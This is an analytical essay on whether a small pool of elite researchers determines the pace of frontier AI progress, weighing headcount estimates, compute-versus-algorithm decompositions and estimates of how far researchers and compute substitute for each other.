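# Whether a few hundred researchers determine the pace of frontier AI progress

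## The claim, the estimates behind it and what would test it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and compete for many of the same researchers. Executives, investors and reporters often say that only a few hundred people in the world know how to build such models. This leads easily to the scarcity claim, that a few hundred researchers determine how fast frontier AI advances.

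Employers act as if something like this claim were true. They offer some researchers the pay of professional athletes, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described labs that are automating AI research while still placing "extraordinary value on a tiny number of humans" who can direct it. But high pay shows only what employers expect from a researcher. The speed of progress might depend far more on computing power, the large engineering teams around the famous researchers, or knowledge that the whole field already has.

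### Who gave which number

One much-repeated figure came from a journalist's question. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the interviewer asked Naveen Rao, vice president of AI at the data company Databricks, whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model. "Yeah," Rao answered, and compared the search for such people to looking for LeBron James. Rao knew the market both as a recruiter for Databricks and as a seller, since Databricks had bought his start-up, MosaicML, for $1.3 billion the year before. The Blaze, an American opinion outlet, quotes an undated remark by Rao that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise. If both quotations are accurate, his estimates differ by a factor of almost five.

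Reporters have published a similar range of estimates. In May 2025, eight people told Reuters, in a story carried by Gulf Times, that the elite numbered anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand. A month later, Fortune (2025) gave "fewer than 1,000 individuals worldwide", citing several unnamed insiders. In May 2026, Quirino Mealha wrote of "perhaps only a few hundred people" in the Euronews article *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, without naming a source.

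The most specific estimate comes from 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article by the technology outlet 36Kr on China's market for AI researchers. A headhunter who goes by York told 36Kr that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. York earns a living from that scarcity, but a recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gave a similar figure, saying that the company's list of targets had at most a few hundred names when it began looking for core researchers in 2024. York's estimate for China alone is hard to reconcile with the estimate of "a couple hundred" for the entire world, because together they would mean that hardly anyone outside China can do the job.

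Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disagrees with all of these estimates. He told CNBC in August 2025 that OpenAI could probably find many thousands of capable people, and that tens or hundreds of thousands probably exist (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). He had an interest in giving a high estimate, since Meta was then making very large offers to his staff, and an employer in that position gains if people believe its staff are replaceable. In late 2023, before Meta's campaign, he had marvelled on Twitter at "10,000x" researchers, people worth ten thousand ordinary ones.

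The gap between 200 and 100,000 may exist largely because York and Altman were counting different people. York meant people who can lead a large training run now, which in practice means people who have worked on one. Altman meant people able to make discoveries, whether or not they have had the chance. Both could be right. It would then matter how long someone in Altman's group takes to become able to lead a large training run, and neither man estimated that.

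None of the estimates rests on a published count. The closest to one is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. It starts from the 25,677 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and traces the education and workplaces of more than 10,000 of them. Peking University came first among institutions, but the study measures who publishes, and a conference paper doesn't prove that its author could run the training of a frontier model. Even the number of people the leading companies employ is hard to establish from outside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has to estimate current staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic from sporadic reports.

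### How companies build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect, filter and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model gradually learns general patterns. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour.

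Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills, using less computing power but much more labour than pre-training. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage produces reasoning models, which learn to work through a question at length before answering, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then add the surrounding software (a chat window, web access, filters) and release the product. Some companies only sell access, while others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

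Developers spend most of their research and development computing budget before the run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of it. They put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, on generating artificial training data and on models that were never released. The sample is small and the error margins are wide, but in all three companies most of the money went on finding out what works.

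A few terms follow from this. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Research compute is the computing power that goes into experiments. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods or data that reach the same capability with less compute, and effective compute combines the two sources of improvement:

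effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

If researchers double the efficiency of their methods, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what used to take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So a company can get the same gain by finding better methods or by doubling the operations in the run.

The scarce people supposedly contribute by improving efficiency. Part of their value is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and reading the results correctly. Another part is knowing the training recipe, meaning the choices of data, model size, settings and order of steps behind a run, much of which is unpublished. According to 华尔街见闻, one complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so a mistake may cost more than several researchers' salaries. Someone who has already made such mistakes elsewhere can save a new employer from repeating them.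 Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that it comes from experience and is hard to write down. In June 2025, one person described it to the Wall Street Journal as "tribal knowledge", and the newspaper called it almost impossible to replicate. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* reproduces the passage.

Rao distinguished between researchers and infrastructure talent, the people who build and run the software and the machines. The headline numbers do not make this distinction clear. He told The Verge that scaling a model up takes infrastructure talent, and he saw that pool growing. His estimate of "under 1,000" covered researchers. A frontier model needs both groups, so a count of the researchers alone does not give the number of people whose absence would stop the work.

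### Three readings of the claim

The scarcity claim can mean at least three things. On the pace reading, these researchers set the speed of the whole frontier AI field, which would advance more slowly without them. On the lead reading, they determine which company is ahead. On the replacement reading, no employer could replace them within a year or two, either by hiring or by training others.

A small group of researchers could determine which company leads without determining how fast the field advances. Suppose five companies are close to the same improvement in training. One employs the ten best specialists and finds it in January, a second finds it in February, and the other three find it by May. The first company leads for a month because of those ten people. Without them, the second company would still find the improvement in February, so the field would lose only one month. If nobody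 else had been within three years of the idea, the ten would have determined the pace as well as the lead. Their effect on the pace therefore depends heavily on how many others are close behind, which a count of top researchers doesn't measure.

A small group could also raise the pace of the whole field without giving any employer a lasting advantage. 36Kr's article compares the field's recipes to those of a few star cooks. When a cook changes restaurants, the recipe spreads, so no restaurant stays ahead for long and the general standard rises. Rao said in his interview that Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had started late and caught up fast, which fits this account. He thought they caught up because progress had essentially stopped, but advances over the next two years undercut that explanation.

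A ByteDance employee told 36Kr that the company's model group, Seed, keeps two teams of similar ability in core areas, so that if a rival hires one away entirely, the other can replace it. This is a single insider's account, and the same article reports that Seed lost nearly 70 key technical staff in a year and that ByteDance raised pay across the company. If the account is right, a company with enough money can protect itself against losing particular people, though it does so by employing more people with the same scarce skills.

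The readings differ most usefully in what they lead one to expect from events that outsiders can observe.

| Kind of event | Pace reading | Lead reading | Replacement reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | The frontier slows if such people stop doing frontier work; a move to a rival changes little overall | The old employer slips and the new one gains | The old employer's work in that area stalls for a year or more |
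| Hiring campaigns | Reshuffling the same people leaves the field's speed roughly unchanged | The buyer gains more ground than its compute would explain | Companies that fail to buy such people cannot train their own in time |
| New companies | Founders from the pool go on producing the advances that move the frontier, given compute | A start-up with several of them and enough compute soon competes for first place | The company they left takes more than a year to recover |
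| Outsiders | Teams with nobody from the pool produce no advance that moves the frontier | Such teams may follow but do not overtake | Such teams need longer than a year or two to reach frontier level |
| Replication | Teams outside the pool rarely reach the same advance independently | The first company stays ahead until rivals hire its people | Rivals without those people cannot reproduce the advance within a year or two |

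Evidence from replication needs the most careful interpretation. Copying is easier than discovering, because the copyist knows that the thing can work and roughly where to look. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. Such fast replication shortens any lead and counts against the replacement reading. It barely weakens the pace reading, since a few people might still originate what many can copy. Evidence against the pace reading would have to come from cases where separate teams arrived at the same idea without a model to follow. Distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), makes replication even harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation needs an existing teacher and so cannot directly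 advance the state of the art. A company that catches up this way has shown little about whether its staff could have built the teacher.

### Why the cases are hard to read

Strong researchers tend to work at the labs with the most compute. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that he chose the company in 2023 because it would put people and compute behind his work, even though it was not his best financial offer. Axios reported that top researchers generally weigh access to compute and a company's prospects of leading the field. Epoch AI thinks that the labs with the most compute probably also have the best talent. When such a lab produces the best model, its success is equally consistent with the claim that scarce talent sets the pace and the view that compute explains nearly all progress. Departures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If people leave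 a company because they expect it to fall behind, its later decline doesn't show how much their leaving hurt it.

A large supply of compute also makes one person's contribution look larger. Rao described a programmer from one of his earlier companies who was by then at OpenAI. The programmer's code ran whenever an OpenAI model answered a user, and Rao estimated that "this one guy" had saved $4 billion. The same code would have saved a small fraction of that on a small company's chips.

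Rapid growth in compute also makes it hard to measure one researcher's effect. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind most current models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in that same year, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI's models improve sharply after his arrival, no outsider will be able to say how much of the improvement was his. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold each year. If its compute grows at the same rate, it doubles every six months, and a researcher whose ideas made training 20 per cent more efficient would add as much as ordinary growth adds in about seven weeks. That gain would be very valuable to the company but very hard to see in a chart of its models' scores.

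Timing also makes a researcher's effect harder to judge. Companies spend on research months before a model appears, so a researcher who leaves in June may have shaped the model released in the autumn. Researchers' moves also affect one another, since one or two prominent hires attract others and a prominent exit can set off more. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who stay, which would slow a lab down even if everyone who left were easy to replace.

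The most informative cases are therefore companies that had top researchers or ample compute but not both at once, such as a start-up with famous founders and few chips, or a rich company that had the chips first and hired the researchers later. Even these cases need careful reading, because a start-up that fails for lack of compute may still have had exceptional founders. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) warned that even the smartest approach in AI needs enormous resources.

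## How much of frontier progress comes from compute

One company's record rarely shows how much of its progress came from its researchers and how much from its chips. Comparing many models can partly separate the two, because models differ in training compute, release date and developer, and a statistical analysis can estimate how much each matters. If compute explained nearly all of the differences between frontier models, a few researchers' private methods could explain very little.

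Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the most direct comparison of this kind. They worked out the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and recorded each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

### What 809 models show

Mertens and colleagues fitted one equation to all the models:

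log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is 0 at a score of 50 per cent, −1.39 at 20 per cent and +1.39 at 80 per cent. The period term measures the algorithmic progress that the whole field shares, which is the improvement common to models of the same date after accounting for compute. The developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", which may consist of better data, better engineering or a stronger model to learn from. The remainder covers any other differences between models from the same company.

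A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so any other term can be converted into a multiple of compute. The period term for the last months of the sample is 0.69. To gain as much, a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times the compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). By the same conversion, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. Within companies, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

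These are large numbers, but the compute behind the best model in the sample grew about 5,000-fold. For a model that scores 20 per cent, multiplying compute by 5,000 (3.7 tenfold steps) would add 2.92 to its log-odds, raising them from −1.39 to 1.53 and its score to about 82 per cent. The 7.5-fold gain from shared progress would raise the same model's score only to about 33 per cent.

| Change, starting from a score of 20 per cent | Equivalent multiple of compute | Added log-odds | New score |
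|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute at the top of the sample | 5,000 | 2.92 | 82% |
| Shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Most efficient developer instead of a small one | 61 | 1.41 | 51% |
| Efficient instead of inefficient model from one company | 41 | 1.27 | 47% |

These scores are rough because the coefficient of 0.79 has a standard error of 0.19. Within the 95 per cent confidence interval, 5,000 times more compute could bring the model's score to anywhere from 53 to 95 per cent.

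Mertens and colleagues then estimated each factor's contribution in two ways, with very different results. For the whole sample, they used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores, the developer 14 per cent and shared progress about 7 per cent, while 47 per cent remained unexplained. For the best models alone, they attributed 77 per cent of performance to compute at the start of the period and 88 per cent at the end, which is the source of their headline figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top score rose by 2.5 log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The remainder lowered the score by 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's models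 than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

The headline figure depends heavily on the comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, which were released 19 months apart and differ about 5,000-fold in training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, or about 13-fold over 19 months. One reason for the gap between 13 and 5,000 is that Llama 2 was not at the frontier, since OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. Another is that the compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, is an outsider's estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. With the coefficient of 0.79, a 13-fold increase in compute adds about 0.9 log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress over roughly the same time. Compute would still contribute more than shared progress, but only a little over half of their combined total.

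Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures and again found that compute contributed the most. The best model in this version was DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its compute figure appears to count all 671 billion of the model's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion at a time. Correcting for this would cut compute's contribution from 1.5 log-odds to about 0.5, out of a total rise of 1.8.

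Extra compute also helped less among large models. In the half of the major developers' models with the most compute, a tenfold increase added 0.47 log-odds instead of 0.79, and shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 51 instead of 7.5. These numbers are uncertain because that half has only 61 models, but those models are the closest to the frontier.

Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, because nobody had published how much compute those models use while answering. When they added ten of them, frontier progress depended less on compute, though it remained the largest factor. On a second test, of difficult mathematics, compute's share was 73 to 75 per cent. The data end in March 2025, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that capabilities then improved for a year without much growth in training compute. The range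 of 80 to 90 per cent is therefore best taken as a high estimate for a particular test and period.

The evidence that companies' own methods matter is strongest among small models. The compute needed to reach a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and company methods contributed about as much to this as shared progress did. Some of this advantage may have come from synthetic training data, which developers often generate with a larger model whose own training compute isn't counted. Microsoft had one of the highest efficiency estimates, and Epoch AI uses its Phi models as an example of how far synthetic data can reduce the compute a model needs.

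The estimates are too imprecise to show whether OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that the scarcity claim is mostly about, have a large private advantage in efficiency or none. The estimates put the three companies at roughly 9 to 13 times the efficiency of small developers, but in each case the standard error is nearly as large as the underlying estimate.

### Why a good method is worth more with more compute

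Outside this study, estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. Epoch AI collected estimates whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a twofold yearly gain in efficiency would account for 30 per cent of the growth in effective compute (measured in logarithms), and a tenfold gain would account for 59 per cent. Whether compute or methods contribute more therefore depends on where in Epoch AI's range the true figure lies.

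Calculations like this assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch to the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements combined delivered only 7.9-fold.

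They then trained transformers of increasing size alongside LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer. In both designs, prediction error falls towards a floor as compute grows, and the part above the floor follows a power law:

- transformer: error above the floor ∝ compute^(−0.093)
- LSTM: error above the floor ∝ compute^(−0.067)

Ten times more compute removes about 19 per cent of the transformer's remaining error and 14 per cent of the LSTM's. An LSTM therefore needs a growing multiple of the transformer's compute to match it, and at these rates the multiple nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues measured multiples of 7.9 and 29 at two points in their experiments. Extrapolating, they estimated a multiple of about 77 for the training budgets of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, and 352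 for those of 2023, even for an early version of the design.

The second method whose value grew with scale was a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models and comparatively little into more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that the two should grow about equally. With 100 times more compute, a developer following the older rule would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more data, while one following the Chinchilla rule would increase each about tenfold. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the older rule's imbalance worsens as compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute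 budgets, assuming that developers had followed the older rule. For many models, outsiders don't know whether they had.

Together, these inventions could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, with two scale-dependent methods, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, supplying 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. The same inventions would have produced only about a 20-fold gain at a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a millionth of a large 2023 run. The total is uncertain because it rests on tiny models and on an extrapolation across roughly five orders of magnitude that Epoch AI called heroic when discussing an earlier version of the paper. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can move the total as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold, though the transformer and the Chinchilla rule still supply most of the gain throughout that range.

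This result means that the measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model used as a baseline. As budgets rise, the efficiency advantage of each new transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year even if nobody invents anything further, while its advantage over an earlier transformer does not grow. Rapid measured progress is therefore weak evidence that researchers are steadily producing new ideas.

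The transformer alone supplied 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that a rare invention can matter more than years of small improvements. This supports the claim that a few hundred researchers determine the pace of progress. But Google published the idea, and any company could then benefit more from it by buying more chips, which weakens the claim.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* by sorting inventions into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at any scale, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even do harm, until models become large. From published results, they estimated that the transformer, a compute-dependent advance, cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. In one comparison on English-to-German translation, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP outperformed the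 best earlier system, which had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The compute-independent advances they examined each cut compute by less than a factor of two.

Their own experiments support this sorting only partly. They trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding different techniques to each:

| Technique | Their classification | Compute saving, smaller model | Compute saving, larger model |
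|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

A figure below 1 means the technique wasted compute. The two dependent techniques improved with model size, as Sanderson and colleagues expected, but neither did better than the plain model. The supposedly independent ones lost much of their value in the larger model, so they may depend on scale too, but in the opposite direction. The experiment used two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, so it can show the direction of these effects but not how large they would be at the frontier.

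Researchers with little compute may never recognise the most valuable methods if those methods look unimpressive in small tests. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argued that large-scale compute therefore gives a company an advantage in research as well as in training. He also reported that Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, had objected that skilled people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though there were fewer truly frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, enough to reveal much of what happens at scale.

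Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) goes further, arguing that if nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at 2026 compute budgets that somebody would soon notice. More compute would then reduce the research taste needed to recognise a good method. That weakens the claim that a few hundred researchers determine the pace of progress, because an idea that only a few people could have spotted early may become obvious to many a few years later. However, the argument still requires someone to try the idea.

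### What it costs to invent a method

The original experiments behind most known methods used little compute by frontier standards. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers described their training in detail. For each, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and the capacity of the hardware. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. On the trend that Gundlach and colleagues follow, a frontier run in 2023 used about 300 times as much.

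Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations under a legal limit on compute equal to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. A limit of eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would also have allowed about half. He concluded that such caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His count weights every innovation equally, but a few may supply most of the gain. The experiments for the Chinchilla rule took about 10²³ FLOP, far more than the GPT-2 limit allows. The transformer would have met the limit, but nobody could then have trained the large models in which it proved most valuable. Half of the innovations could therefore account for much less than half of the progress.

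The compute in published papers also understates how much research requires. Barnett left out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on and later tests at larger scale. Some researchers, though, could have managed with less compute than they used. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett's trend puts the median at 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A small group with good ideas but little hardware had better prospects in 2017 than it will have in 2028.

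Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and universities the other seven. The work came from the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Canada and elsewhere, which suggests that no one small group originates everything important. But the list covers only pretraining methods in open-weight models, so it cannot include anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has kept secret.

### What a large compute share leaves for researchers

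Even if compute explained 90 per cent of the differences between frontier models, researchers could still have contributed more than 10 per cent of the progress, because they have to make the compute usable. When developers train larger models on more chips, calculations become unstable, memory runs out and communication between machines slows the work. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) argues that much research on model design has consisted of removing such obstacles. It reports experiments combining model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, in which better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by a factor of only 3.7. It warns against concluding that design mattered less, because the training runs, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, were too small to run into most of the obstacles that the designs had overcome.

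Nine of the innovations on Barnett's list are ways to spread training across many chips. They let a company train a larger model without making each operation more productive. In the equation that Mertens and colleagues used, the benefit of these innovations appears as additional compute, although people had to invent them.

People also decide how much to scale. If researchers persuade a company to spend ten times as much on its next model, and the model turns out far better, the improvement counts as a compute gain in the equation. The first such decision may take unusual judgement. Once one company has shown that the larger model works, its rivals mainly need money and chips to follow.

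A factor can also be essential without explaining any differences. Every commercial flight has a pilot, so having one doesn't explain why some flights arrive later than others. Similarly, if every frontier company employs enough capable people, their contribution is the same everywhere and can't explain differences between companies. Data on the 809 models therefore can't show what would happen to a company that lost all of its experienced researchers, which is what the replacement reading is about. They also don't show to what extent better researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

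The lead reading is easier to test against these numbers, because a private method gives a company a lead only if it makes that company's models better than its rivals'. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes about 2 times and occasionally about 10 times. If the company with the method stops growing, a rival whose compute grows fivefold a year makes up for a 1.2-fold advantage within weeks, a twofold one in five months and a tenfold one in 17 months. If both keep growing at the same rate, the advantage lasts until the rival finds the method, copies it or buys chips faster. So only the rarest kind of secret could by itself keep a company ahead of a better-equipped rival for more than a year.

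## Whether better researchers can make up for scarce compute

A company with fewer chips than its rivals might make up for the shortage with better researchers, if those researchers learn more from each experiment. But better researchers might not be enough, because some methods can only be shown to work in large experiments, which take the same number of chips whoever designs them. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can work around a shortage of one by buying more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits progress.

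### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They treat a company's research input as a combination of research compute (K) and researchers (L):

research input = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to people. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, because σ is the same for any mix of inputs. In the model, a larger research input makes algorithms improve faster, but less than proportionally if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

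Outsiders can't observe a company's research input, but they can estimate what the company buys. If it gets its research done at the lowest possible cost, its purchases follow a simple rule:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Here σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 were from DeepMind. Their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would mean that researchers and compute are easy to substitute for each other.

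Whitfill and Wu then redefined K, their measure of compute, as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Their reasoning was that if researchers can trust a new method only after testing it on something close to a frontier model, a useful experiment takes more compute as frontier models grow. A company whose training runs grow fivefold then needs five times the research compute to run the same number of experiments. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

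The two results differ because compute became cheaper relative to wages when measured per unit, but more expensive when measured per near-frontier experiment. As the unit price fell sharply relative to wages, companies bought so much more compute that the share of their spending on wages fell, as happens when buyers treat two inputs as substitutes. But training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to these experiments, which is how buyers treat complements.

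The data are too weak to settle which description is right. The headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. That implies research used about nine times as much compute as training, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training. An error in the ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's two estimates if it were the same factor every year, but both could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

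This affects the near-zero estimate more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't show how companies would respond to a change. Training compute also appears on both sides of the fitted equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.

The higher estimate is also sensitive to the method and data used. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make people and chips weak complements rather than substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onwards, they estimated σ at 1.49, with an error margin that easily includes values below 1.

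Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against the view that algorithmic progress requires near-frontier experiments. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. But Gundlach and colleagues found that measured efficiency can keep rising with scale even when nobody invents anything, so a slowdown in invention could have gone unnoticed.

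Modellers have no good number for AI research, so they borrow from other parts of the economy. Forethought discusses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argues that the figure for AI research is probably higher, because factories have no equivalent of running a smaller experiment or stopping a bad one early. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, taken from a model of AI automation. Better data would have to come from the companies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, data and experiments.

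### Adding researchers and losing them

A worked example shows how much depends on σ. Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight and both start at 1, so research input is also 1, and compute then stays fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research input with ten times the researchers | Research input with half the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 73% |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 67% |
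| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |

When people and compute are complements, adding researchers helps little, but losing them does the most harm. At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the research input. At 0, hiring adds nothing, while each departure reduces output proportionally. A company could therefore be right to pay heavily to keep its researchers even if doubling their number would gain it little.

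Growth in compute can also raise or lower the value of extra researchers, depending on σ. With both inputs at 1 and σ at 0.5, doubling the researchers raises research input by 33 per cent. If compute first grows tenfold, the same doubling raises it by 83 per cent, because researchers have become the scarce input. With σ at 2.58, the tenfold growth in compute instead reduces the gain from doubling the researchers from 47 per cent to 17 per cent. Rapidly rising pay during a rapid expansion of compute fits the lower value of σ better, although pay can rise for several other reasons.

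None of this yet supports the claim that a few hundred people set the pace. If a company loses 200 of its 4,000 researchers, its research input falls by about 2.5 per cent at every positive elasticity in the table, and by 5 per cent at an elasticity of zero. This calculation follows Whitfill and Wu in treating all researchers as interchangeable, but a small group can matter greatly only if its members are much better than their colleagues.

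Tadepalli illustrates the difference with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A model that counts only units of research labour implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible.

### How much better the best researchers are

The difference between Radford and the students is partly research taste. The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) also includes setting research directions in taste, and treats coding ability separately. In its model of AI progress, a company's research effort is its taste multiplied by the rate at which it can run experiments, so someone with twice the taste gets twice the progress from the same experiments.

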